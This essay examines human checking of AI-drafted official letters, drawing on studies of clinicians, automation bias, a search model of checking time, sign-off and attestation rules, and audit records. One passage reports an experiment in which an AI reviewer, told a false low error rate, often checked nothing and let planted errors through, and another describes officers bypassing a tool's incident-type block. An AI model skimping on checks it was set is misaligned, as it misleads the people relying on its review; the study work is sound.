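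This is right about a reviewer who has only the draft. The mother's letter would read just as smoothly if no complaint route existed. But many official letters are more predictable than legal research, where nobody can list in advance every precedent that might matter to a case. When an authority refuses a child a place, for example, the *School Admission Appeals Code* sets out what it must tell the parents: the reason, the right to appeal, the deadline, the contact details and the need to give grounds in writing. A policy team could write a similar list for replies to parents who ask about appeals, and include the complaint route. Each reviewer would then only have to check that the draft gives the route, without having to work out what letters of that kind should contain.

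Experiments with AI checkers partly support this approach. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed one fact from each of a set of accurate medical consultation notes and asked language models to find the flawed notes. The models found it much easier to tell notes with added or altered facts from the originals. Telling a model to check for completeness as well as accuracy did not help much. In one version, the model flagged 40% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete ones.

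The model did better when it first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even the version that caught the most flagged only 37% of the incomplete notes, though it wrongly flagged just 6% of the complete ones.

The quality of the list made a large difference. Fox and colleagues measured how often each method rated a flawed note below its complete version, where guessing would score 0.5. A checklist of about 25 items, which a model generated from the transcript, scored 0.65, hardly better than the best method without a list. A list of about 62 facts scored 0.82. In a separate comparison, about 39 well-chosen facts worked roughly as well as 62. In an office, then, a form with a box marked "complete?" would be unlikely to help, while a list of what an appeals reply must contain might. That list can't be drawn from the mother's email alone, which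 would never produce an entry for the complaint route because she does not know that one exists.

These results are for machines, and human reviewers may not always miss omissions more often than errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they missed most of both. But doctors already have an idea of what a good reply to a patient contains, and a new member of a correspondence team may not have a similar idea of what a letter should contain. Finding an omission takes extra work in either case.

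Simply asking a second AI model to find and fix errors may not be enough to do that work. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed 240 sets of answers, some with two wrong entries added and some with two correct ones removed. The two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the additions but recovered only 10% and 15% of the removals. The largest recovered 38%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each set that was already correct. All three were versions of Qwen2.5, an older model family, so current models may do better.

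Links from each sentence to its source can also help, mainly with errors in what the draft says. A link beside "within 20 days" would take the reviewer to the rule about school days, and they might reach the section on complaints if they kept reading. But the tool can link only to passages it used, so a link will not lead directly to something the search missed. A list of the relevant headings in the source, including those the draft did not use, would give the reviewer a better chance of finding what was left out.

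An organisation can also build the list into its software. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Correspondence Drafting Tool* has templates with mandatory fields and a workflow for review and approval. A mandatory field for the complaint route would stop someone from leaving it blank, but they could still enter the wrong one, such as the Ombudsman's address for an academy. Checklists also depend on people doing the checks they tick. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed documents with invented material even though the law firm had a written policy of independently verifying AI output.

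For routine letters, a reviewer with a good list can do much of what Williams considers impossible, because somebody has already redone the work. His argument still applies to an unusual letter that no list covers, and the reviewer has to think through that reply almost from the beginning.

### What a reviewer needs

These checks will work well only if the reviewer knows the subject. Somebody who has handled school appeals will notice that "20 days" should mean school days, and will expect a complaint route. But a wrong suggestion can still mislead an experienced reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

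Reviewers also need the file, including the incoming letter, any earlier correspondence, the current policy and, ideally, the passages the tool used. Without these, they can judge only whether the draft is plausible. They also need to recognise when the file does not contain the answer, as with the mother's exact deadline, so that they do not guess.

Checking a draft takes time, and studies of doctors suggest that AI drafts do not always save any. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* includes a study of 10,679 replies to patients in which access to AI drafts increased the time doctors spent reading but did not change the time they spent replying. Researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors concluded that editing AI drafts may take longer than writing a reply from scratch, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing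 to Patients* (2026). A correspondence officer who has to look up the rules could take even longer.

Finally, reviewers need the power to refuse a draft. The option to rewrite it is of little use if a manager expects them to clear a draft every few minutes. Reviewers must be able to miss a target, ask the policy team a question or write the letter themselves. Williams gives a lawyer who finds verification too burdensome five options: decline the task, do without the tool, use it only for parts the lawyer can check, verify everything anyway, or verify what is possible and accept the remaining risk. A government department usually has to answer its mail, so it can rarely decline the task. If reviewers also lack the time or authority for the next three options, they will accept the remaining risk, often without knowing what it is.

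## How many errors human checking catches

The risk a reviewer takes by approving a draft quickly depends on how many errors a quick check would catch. An error that passes the check and reaches the recipient is an escaped error. To count escaped errors, someone has to recheck letters that reviewers have already approved, but the figures UK departments publish on letters from MPs and peers measure only speed.

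Researchers have started to test generative AI in public bodies. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, tested how generative AI affects performance on complex knowledge work at the Central Bank of Ireland. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran a randomised trial. Neither study closely resembles an official checking a reply to a member of the public.

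Doctors' replies to patients are a closer parallel. Nearly 90% of US health systems have an online portal where patients can write to their care teams, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). In some of these systems, AI drafts a reply and a clinician decides whether to use it.

### Doctors checking replies to patients

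Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, compared the AI drafts that clinicians at Stanford Health Care used with those they discarded. They took 1,570 patient messages from a three-month period, each with the AI draft and the reply the clinician sent. An AI checker searched the drafts for 59 kinds of error. To show it what a good reply looked like, the researchers gave it up to five similar messages from the archive with the clinicians' answers.

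Clinicians used 132 of the drafts, which contained 36 errors, or 0.27 per draft. The 1,438 drafts they discarded contained 989 errors, or 0.69 per draft. The clinicians seem to have been good at avoiding drafts with obvious faults. Incomplete answers to the patient's question were eight percentage points less common in the used drafts than in the discarded ones. Including another patient's data and using the wrong name in the greeting were each more than two points less common.

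Some subtler errors were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used, including failing to refer a patient for more urgent care (higher by 1.1 points) and leaving out advice on what to do if things got worse (higher by 0.4 points). This fits the idea that omissions are harder to spot. But the used drafts contained only 36 errors, so a difference of one point could be due to one or two drafts.

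The study does not show how many errors got past clinicians, because the checker looked at drafts before anyone edited them. A clinician who used a faulty draft may have corrected it. The checker also made mistakes. A physician reviewed 100 of the messages, half of which an automated check had flagged, and found errors in 57, while the checker found errors in 36. In half the cases, the two disagreed about exactly which errors were present.

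The clinicians also achieved their lower error rate by discarding 92% of the drafts. DfE expects a tool to handle 800 of its correspondence team's 1,000 monthly queries, so the team could not discard nearly as large a share of drafts.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) looked at what doctors do when they are expected to work from every draft. Nine ophthalmologists in India who regularly performed cataract surgery answered 144 common questions from patients. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from GPT-4o directly, and a third told the model what to change. Two other doctors then rated each of the 432 answers without knowing how it had been produced.

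| | Written from scratch | Edited directly | Edited by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the doctor changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

With direct editing, doctors left about three-quarters of the drafts unchanged. Judging by the averages, they spent about 21 seconds on each of these. Changing a draft took about as long as writing an answer from scratch, so nearly all the time saved came from the unchanged drafts.

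Giving instructions took longer still. In five cases the software did not do what the doctor asked, for instance deleting the second sentence instead of the third. The interface highlighted each change, which helped doctors notice these errors. A correspondence tool that rewrites letters on request would need similar highlighting, or the reviewer would have to reread the whole letter.

A doctor who leaves a draft unchanged may still have checked it. The raters judged the AI-assisted answers more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those doctors wrote themselves, which were often very short. Some doctors also caught serious mistakes. One corrected a draft's claim that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, because some steps do use needles.

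However, doctors also let through advice they disagreed with. One draft said patients could wash their hair after a week. The doctor who read it would have said two weeks, but left it because it was "not completely wrong". An official might likewise leave in a loosely worded line about an appeal deadline. Sharma and colleagues did not plant errors in the drafts, so their results cannot show what share of errors the doctors caught.

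In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, most of the primary care physicians missed critical mistakes in AI-generated drafts, according to Medical Economics. People may check less carefully in a simulation because no patient can be harmed, but these were qualified doctors reading about their own subject.

### Why people miss errors

Automation bias probably explains some of these misses. *Bias in the Loop* tested it in an experiment with 2,784 people, using a task that resembles office work. As the abstract describes, participants saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports, checked figures that an AI system had extracted from them, and could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong figure when doing so took extra effort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People with more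 favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer errors.

These participants had the source table in front of them, but a sender checking a deadline may have to find the right rule first, and rewrite the paragraph if the deadline is wrong. If rejecting a draft also means explaining the delay to a manager, the easiest option is to accept it.

Training may not solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received language-model suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse.

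In a small study included in the same review, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors, so the drop might be smaller in practice. But the result suggests that reviewers could be less likely to think of a complaint route when they start from a draft that omits one than when they start from a blank page.

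People also defer to other people. In another experiment in the review, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A senior official who glanced at a junior colleague's draft could therefore have missed errors much as one who glances at an AI draft might, but the junior colleague had usually read the file.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's first interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later. A sender whose first 50 drafts are all fine may well check the next one less carefully, even though it is no more likely to be correct than the earlier ones.

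### A model of checking time

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple way to estimate how much difference checking time makes. The model comes from search theory, which a researcher for the US Navy set out in the 1940s. It treats checking as a search for a fault that may or may not be there. If a draft contains a fault, the chance that the reviewer finds it within *V* minutes is

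1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time it takes to find a fault. The formula assumes that a reviewer who has not yet found the fault has the same chance of finding it in each new minute. After κ minutes the reviewer will have found it 63% of the time, and after twice as long, 86% of the time. The remaining faults escape.

Suppose an office sends 800 letters a month, as DfE hopes to do with its tool. Assume that 5% of the drafts are faulty, each with one fault that matters, and that κ is five minutes. Lijo uses the five-minute figure for illustration, and neither it nor the 5% comes from measuring official letters. For comparison, one study in the review by Hu and colleagues found that about 7% of GPT-4's replies to invented messages from cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death.

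On these assumptions, 40 of the 800 drafts are faulty.

| Checking time per letter | Faulty letters caught | Faulty letters sent | Staff hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7 | 33 | 13 |
| 2 minutes | 13 | 27 | 27 |
| 5 minutes | 25 | 15 | 67 |
| 10 minutes | 35 | 5 | 133 |
| 20 minutes | 39 | 1 | 267 |

A reviewer who spends one minute on each letter catches fewer than a fifth of the faulty ones. Spending ten minutes on each catches most of them, but takes 133 hours, or most of a full-time post. Each extra minute per letter catches fewer faulty letters than the one before. The first catches about seven and the tenth only about one, although each takes the office 13 hours.

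The result depends heavily on κ, the average time it takes to find a fault. A ten-minute check lets through about 15 faulty letters if κ is ten minutes, but fewer than one if κ is two and a half minutes. Halving κ lets an office halve its checking time and still catch as many faults. Links to sources and lists of required content are therefore valuable because they shorten the search.

The formula probably overestimates how many omissions reviewers catch, since it assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any fault. Someone who does not know that parents can complain about an appeal panel could read the draft for 20 minutes without noticing that the complaint route is missing. The formula also leaves out tiredness, so it assumes that reviewers check the 150th letter of the week as carefully as the first.

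### How long a check is worth making

Lijo also works out how long it makes sense to keep checking. This depends on *c*, the time it takes to deal with an error after it has escaped, and *R*, the time it takes to repair one that the reviewer finds. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of faulty drafts is above

*q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

When the share of faulty drafts, *q*, is above the threshold *q*†, the best checking time is κ × ln(*q*/*q*†). In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, a repair takes ten minutes and an escaped error takes ten hours to put right, so the threshold is about 0.85%. For the office with 5% faulty drafts, the best checking time would be about nine minutes, and roughly seven faulty letters a month would still go out.

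An office will check too little if it counts only its own time when estimating the harm a faulty letter does. Suppose it replaces the ten hours with the one hour it needs to answer a complaint and send a corrected letter. The threshold then rises to 10%, and since only 5% of the office's drafts are faulty, it would not check any of them under the formula. But if a faulty letter causes a mother to miss the deadline to appeal for her daughter's school place, the harm to her is far greater than the loss of an hour of an official's time.

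### What over-trust costs

So far the reviewer has known how often the drafts are wrong. Suppose instead that staff believe 0.5% of drafts are faulty when the true figure is still 5%. Their estimate is below the 0.85% threshold, so in the model they stop checking, and all 40 faulty letters go out instead of about seven. The office saves nine minutes of checking per letter, but after counting the time lost to the extra errors, it is about 16 minutes per letter worse off, or more than 200 hours a month.

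Lijo calculates that a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* loses κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft overall, provided drafts are wrong often enough that even an over-trusting reviewer checks a little. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer who underestimates the rate tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per draft, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses only about seven.

Measuring only the time spent on each letter makes the over-trusting team look more efficient, because it leaves out the later work of dealing with missed errors. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who receive the same AI draft with two wrong figures in it. One checks it against the sources, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes, leaving somebody else to deal with the wrong figures.

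An office can avoid this by measuring the error rate before it reduces checking. If the true rate is *q*, the chance that *k* thoroughly audited drafts are all clean is (1 − *q*)^*k*. At the threshold rate *q*†, this chance falls to 5% after roughly 3/*q*† audits, or 352 in Lijo's example. If all of those audits are clean, the office can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the threshold.

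The drafts also have to be of the same kind. An office that audited 352 letters about school appeals would learn little about its letters on free schools, which draw on a different briefing pack. If a policy team rewrote the appeals pack, the old audits would no longer be a good guide to new appeals letters either. A correspondence team that handles many subjects might therefore have enough letters to justify lighter checking only on its busiest subjects.

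### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions, but the reviewers were AI models, so the results do not directly apply to people. One model drafted short financial briefs, each with nine figures from the filings of three companies, and Lijo put a wrong figure into some of them. A second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the briefs and could look up the correct figures one line at a time. Its instructions set a penalty for each lookup and a much larger one for each error it missed.

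In the main test, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When the instructions gave this rate correctly, no brief went out with a wrong figure. When they gave it as 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the wrong figures went out because it had not looked up those lines.

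Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified, but it did not help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Human reviewers may respond differently, but this result is a reason to test whether a warning such as "AI can make mistakes" at the top of a drafting tool changes how carefully people check.

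The results differed from the model in two ways. The formula predicts that checking time rises gradually with the error rate, but the AI reviewer almost always checked either everything or nothing. When it looked up all nine lines, it caught every planted error, whereas under the formula some errors always get through. A reviewer can tell when it has finished checking a brief with nine figures, but this is rarely possible with official letters.

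### Reasons to think checking works better

Clinicians in real hospitals are more selective than the simulations might suggest. Hu and colleagues found that clinicians in pilot projects used no more than 20% of AI drafts on average. In one project, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also describes a near-universal need for edits before sending.

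But doctors were also free to ignore a draft they disliked and start with a blank reply, and many did. Giving officials the same freedom might protect the public, but the office would then save much less time than planned.

Careful review can also remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, describes research in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors may be easier to catch than a wrong deadline, because a misheard word often looks out of place. In simulations with AI-drafted notes, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note, much longer than a quick read.

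Letters that people write without AI contain errors too. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, presents clinically relevant errors from both physicians' and a chatbot's replies, but the examples do not show which made more mistakes. Among the ophthalmologists, the answers written from scratch received the most "harmful" ratings. If 5% of an office's old letters were wrong, 33 uncaught errors a month from AI drafts would be a slight improvement on the 40 it used to send. To find out whether AI drafting had reduced errors, the office would have to audit the final letters from both methods without telling the auditors which was which.

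Newer models may reduce errors more than better checking would. Most of the evidence on patient messages comes from older systems, and all seven studies that Hu and colleagues found in working hospital systems used GPT-4. In Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model than the reviewer, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. If only 1% of the 800 drafts were faulty, a one-minute check would miss about seven faulty drafts, close to the five that a ten-minute check would miss if 5% were faulty.

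Better drafts do not always mean fewer escaped errors, though. In Lijo's model, reviewers who know that the drafts have improved spend less time checking them. The work goes faster, but the number of escaped errors stays about the same until the error rate falls below the threshold.

The errors that remain may also be harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* argues that as AI improves, it may make fewer obvious mistakes and more that readers fail to recognise, though it bases this on one small test. Researchers studying visual search have also found that people tend to miss things they rarely encounter.

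### What caseload does to a duty to check

A reviewer who spends seven hours a day on letters can give ten minutes each to 42 of them, or about two minutes each to 200. On the assumptions above, a reviewer with 200 letters would let two-thirds of the faulty ones go out, even if they knew the subject and concentrated all day. Heavier caseloads probably also make people less careful. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, warns that reviewers perform worse under real workflow pressure.

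The same written instruction to check every letter can therefore lead to very different checks, depending on the caseload. At 42 letters a day, a reviewer can compare the facts with their sources and look for what is missing, but at 200 the reviewer may do little more than read each draft and make sure it sounds right.

Plans for AI drafting can count the time saved on writing but leave out the time needed for checking. Researchers at New York University found that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, or 7% of the total, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. A reply must therefore still have taken more than four minutes. If DfE sets its reviewers' caseloads by the one minute it expects drafting to take, they will have almost no time to check.

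An office that does not have ten minutes to check every letter could spend more time on those where an error would do most harm. Suppose a quarter of its 800 letters contain a deadline or a decision. Checking each of those for 20 minutes and the rest for one minute each would take 77 hours a month. If errors were spread evenly, reviewers would miss almost none in the important letters and about 25 in the others. Dividing the same 77 hours equally among all the letters would let through fewer errors, about 13, but three of them would be in the important letters, where an error could lose somebody a school place.

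This works only if the office can tell in advance which letters need attention. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) assessed about 7,000 checks that an AI system had made on 200 applications. On average, 76% needed no human intervention, because they were either correct or wrong in an obvious way. This gives some idea of how much checking an office might save, but the researchers knew the figure only after comparing the results with the correct answers, and somebody still has to read the obvious mistakes.

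An office can replace the assumptions in these calculations with its own figures. It could estimate the error rate for each subject by auditing a sample of drafts, and κ by planting known faults in test drafts and timing how long reviewers take to find them. A manager could then estimate how many faulty letters a reviewer would miss at a given caseload before assigning it.

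## What sign-off commits a person to, and what records must show

Sign-off is a person's recorded approval of a letter for dispatch. The record looks the same whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on the letter or two before pressing send. If the letter turns out to be wrong, who should answer for it depends partly on what the reviewer was claiming when they approved it.

### Four claims behind one button

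Signing off a letter could mean that the signer wrote it, has read it, has verified it, or has the authority to send it. Nobody can verify a letter without reading it, but otherwise these claims are largely independent. For example, a minister can have authority over a letter without having read it, and a junior official can verify every fact in a letter that only someone senior may send.

The invented reply to the mother appealing for a school place gave the wrong deadline, left out how to complain and promised to contact the school. The table shows what each claim would have required of the sender.

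| Claim | What makes it true | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| I wrote this | The person chose the content and can give reasons for it | Nobody in the office can explain where "20 days" came from |
| I have read it | The person read the whole letter and the mother's email | Even the promise to contact the school slips through |
| I have verified it | The person compared the facts with a current source and looked for gaps | The letter goes out with the wrong deadline and no complaint route |
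| I have authority to send it | The office lets this person make the commitments in the letter | The mother relies on a promise that nobody agreed to keep |

AI drafting separates writing, reading and verifying, which used to happen largely together. DfE staff adapt the tool's output "if needed" and then email it, so they can send a letter without having written, read or verified any of it. The email system will record a name and a time whether or not anyone checked the letter.

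This can lead to honest misunderstandings. When a manager asks whether somebody approved the mother's letter, the manager may want to know whether anyone checked its facts, while the employee who answers "yes" may mean only that it read well.

### Deputies, rubber stamps and autopens

People have long signed documents through other people or machines. An assistant may sign "p.p." on behalf of an absent manager. In *Goodman v J Eban Ltd* (1954), the Court of Appeal in England accepted a solicitor's rubber-stamped signature on a bill. Lord Justice Denning disagreed because anyone can use a rubber stamp, so it does not assure the recipient that the solicitor gave the document any personal attention.

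An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature in ink. In 2005 the US Justice Department advised that the president could sign a bill by telling a subordinate to use one, as long as the president personally decided to sign it.

In all these cases the signature shows that the signatory has adopted the words as their own, whoever wrote them. A minister can adopt an AI draft just as they can an official's. But Denning's objection is stronger for an AI draft, because when an official writes the letter, at least one person has given it some attention. Someone who signs an AI draft that nobody has read is still answerable for it, but their signature should not be taken as evidence of a check.

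### Authors, reviewers and approvers

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings criminal cases in England and Wales, has built some of these distinctions into its drafting tool. The tool takes details from the CPS case management system and uses fixed rules to choose a letter template. If the rules can't determine the template, GPT-4 chooses it. GPT-4 also rewrites legal language in plainer English. An author then edits the draft and adds whatever the case requires, and the software routes it through review and approval. Staff receive a guide to each role's responsibilities.

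In August 2025 about 30 people were using the tool and had made 230 requests. The model wrote an average of 86 tokens (words or parts of words) per request, about a short paragraph. This suggests that the templates and the authors supplied most of a typical letter.

The author could answer for the content, the reviewer for its accuracy and the approver for the authority to send it. However, the published description of the tool does not specify what a reviewer must verify, or whether one person can hold two of the roles. Without those details, three people could read and sign a letter, each assuming that another had checked the facts.

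When the CPS drops or changes a charge, it already divides the work of writing to the victim. The prosecutor explains the decision and is accountable for the explanation's accuracy. A Victim Liaison Unit, whose staff are not legally qualified, completes, checks and sends the letter. A colleague in the unit should also review each letter before it goes. HMCPSI, the CPS inspectorate, assessed 420 of these letters for its report *Quality of Victim Communication and Liaison scheme letters* (2026). Few if any are likely to have come from the AI tool, since most were sent in September and October 2025.

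Inspectors found evidence of peer review for 362 of the letters and judged 37% of those adequate, compared with 36% of the 58 without it. With only 58 letters in the second group, the inspectors could have missed a real gap of about ten percentage points. The reviewed letters may also have been harder, because no one assigned letters to review at random.

The types of fault help explain why peer review made so little difference. Only 47% of the letters explained the decision in enough detail, and 78% gave correct information, down from 86.5% in 2020. HMCPSI concluded that liaison staff improved tone and presentation but could not reliably repair legal reasoning. It also thought it unrealistic to expect all of them to challenge lawyers, particularly where deadlines are strict. A liaison officer who approves such a letter can truthfully say they read it and checked its wording, but probably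 not that they verified the law. The inspectorate suggested that the CPS consider having its legal staff make that check.

### One approver, two approvers or a sample

Offices can organise approval in several ways. Lijo's search model allows a rough comparison, again assuming 800 letters a month, 40 of them faulty, and an average of five minutes to find a fault.

| Approval design | Staff hours a month | Faulty letters sent |
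|---|---|---|
| One person, 5 minutes each | 67 | 15 |
| One person, 10 minutes each | 133 | 5 |
| Two people, 5 minutes each | 133 | 5 |
| Two people, 2 minutes each | 53 | 18 |
| By risk: 20 minutes for 200 letters, 1 minute for 600 | 77 | 25, nearly all low-risk |
| Batch approval after 20 minutes on each of 60 letters | 20 | 37 |

In the model, two people who each check for five minutes catch as many faults as one person who checks for ten. In practice, a second person can catch more if they know something the first does not, such as how parents complain about an appeal panel. But two people can also miss the same faults, for example if both rely on the same outdated briefing pack.

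Adding a second approver can also make checks less careful, because the sender and the approver may each skim the letter and rely on the other to catch faults. If each cuts their check to two minutes, 18 faulty letters go out, more than the 15 that one person checking alone for five minutes would miss. The office would also spend 14 fewer hours on checking, so the arrangement could look more efficient.

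Some evidence suggests that adding a second person does not cure automation bias. In a flight simulator study, *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues compared crews of professional pilots with pilots flying alone and found that the bias persisted in crews. The crews sat side by side, whereas letters usually pass from one desk to another, so the effect may differ. An office could make the sender and approver less tempted to rely on each other by giving them different jobs. For example, the sender could check the facts against their sources while the approver checks only promises, decisions and admissions.

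When approval depends on a letter's risk, the weak point is how letters are sorted. Draft One, a tool that writes police reports from body-camera audio, has a comparable control. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains that police forces can block AI drafts for chosen incident types, and that the tool is off by default for felonies and arrests. But officers enter the incident type themselves, so an officer whose request is blocked can change the entry and try again. The audit trail records the details of each attempt. A correspondence office that lets senders decide which letters are low-risk would need a similar record.

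In batch approval, one person checks a sample and then releases all the letters. This suits replies to a campaign, where a single reading covers hundreds of identical letters. It works badly when each letter is different. If 40 out of 800 letters were faulty, a thorough check of 60 would very probably find at least one, but would stop only about three. With a sample of 20, the chance of finding none would be more than one in three. Sampling is more useful for finding a fault that recurs, such as an outdated standard line, provided somebody then corrects it. All 14 CPS areas have panels that sample letters already sent to victims, but HMCPSI found no consistent process for passing on what the panels learned to the national team that maintains the templates.

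### What a written attestation adds

An attestation, a signed statement that something is true, could remove some of the ambiguity of pressing send. Hundreds of US police departments use Draft One, Axon's AI tool for drafting police reports, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). Before submitting a report, an officer must type their name under a statement that they have "reviewed the report in detail" and made any necessary edits. The default wording adds that they believe the report matches their recollection and are willing to testify to its accuracy. But an officer who works in Axon's separate evidence system can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before having to sign.

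California has made a similar attestation compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025 (KVPR, 2025). Under section 13663 of the California Penal Code, an officer who uses AI for a report must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct". The report must also disclose the use of AI. Until the officer signs, the draft does not count as their statement.

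Police officers were usually present at the events they describe and can check a report against memory, but a correspondence officer cannot check an explanation of school appeals that way. An attestation for letters would therefore need to refer to a source. A sender can know that "I compared the deadline with the current code" is true, and an auditor can test it. The broader statement "This letter is accurate" is harder to make honestly after a two-minute review.

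Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its factual claims have support and its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The lawyer need not have written the filing and does not guarantee that it is right. The committee that drafted the rule said that what counts as reasonable depends partly on how much time the signer had. If the same standard applied to official letters, judging whether a sender had checked a letter properly would include asking how many letters the office had given them that day.

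#### Whether attestations change behaviour

A signature makes it easier to assign blame, but it does not prove that the signer checked the document. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York lawyer Peter LoDuca signed a filing that his colleague Steven Schwartz had researched with ChatGPT. It cited court decisions that did not exist, and LoDuca had not looked any of them up, even though Rule 11 made him answerable for what he signed. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

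This case cannot show how many other lawyers the rule makes more careful. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides more direct evidence from an experiment in which participants did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than those who were not held accountable. But the 2001 study of pilots found no effect from on-screen prompts to verify automated information.

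Neither experiment tested a typed declaration on a letter, but together they suggest that people check more carefully when they expect to explain their work, and that an on-screen reminder has much less effect. If an office never follows up on attestations, staff will probably learn to treat them as a formality. The office could instead pick 40 of its 800 letters each month and ask the senders where the main facts came from. Axon's audit trail labels the typed signature a "liability disclosure", which describes its legal purpose better than any effect on how carefully officers read.

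Draft One also has two optional settings that test more directly whether officers read the report. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a line about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Removing them shows that somebody looked at the page, but a person skimming would notice the squirrels much more easily than a wrong date. A correspondence tool with the same block could instead plant a plausible but wrong deadline and record whether the reviewer caught it before trying to send the letter.

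The other setting requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can meet the target without checking anything. Officers will also have to make pointless edits to good drafts.

Even a careful reviewer needs access to the source. In October 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that Draft One had described a person with a hidden firearm as having threatened a woman's life. In the footage, the woman said there had been no threats. Fradella and White write that an officer caught the error while testing the tool on an old case. By default, new user roles in Axon's system allow officers to read the transcript and generate a draft but not to view the footage, although the manual warns that transcripts can contain misheard words. An officer with only those permissions could sign the attestation in good faith but be unable to verify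 the report fully.

### Records that show who did what

Suppose the mother misses her appeal deadline and complains about the words "within 20 days". The final letter alone doesn't show where the error came from. If the first draft read "20 school days", the sender introduced the error while editing. If the first draft read "20 days" but the briefing pack had "20 school days", the model made the mistake and the sender missed it. If the pack was wrong too, the policy team has to explain why, and other parents have probably received the same advice.

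The table lists the records that would help an investigator tell them apart, and compares them with what California's law requires for police reports.

| Record | What it helps to settle | California's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming letter | What the reply needed to cover | Identify any footage used |
| Prompt | How much the sender steered the draft | None |
| Sources retrieved | Whether the error came from the standard lines | Identify any footage used |
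| Model version | Whether a later test uses the same system | Name the program |
| First draft | Which words the system supplied | Keep as long as the report |
| Edits | What people changed | None, but the two versions show the changes |
| Time spent | Whether a proper check was possible | None |
| Approver | Who signed off | Signature of the person who prepared the report |

Time spent is the least reliable of these. A draft can sit open while the reviewer is at lunch, and staff who know that managers are timing them may leave it open on purpose. But if a two-page letter went out 40 seconds after the tool produced it, nobody verified it.

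The first draft is the most useful record, and until recently Axon's Draft One did not keep it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, investigated the tool in 2025. It quotes an Axon product manager who said the company did not store the original "by design", to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that officers using a word processor do not have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a word processor records one person's thinking, whereas a Draft One report combines text from the company's system with the officer's changes.

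EFF's argument is stronger. When a person writes and rewrites a report, the same author wrote every version and can explain the changes. When an AI writes the first draft, discarding it removes the only reliable way to tell the system's words from the officer's. An officer could then blame the AI for a false statement, and an officer who corrected five errors but missed a sixth could not prove having made the five corrections.

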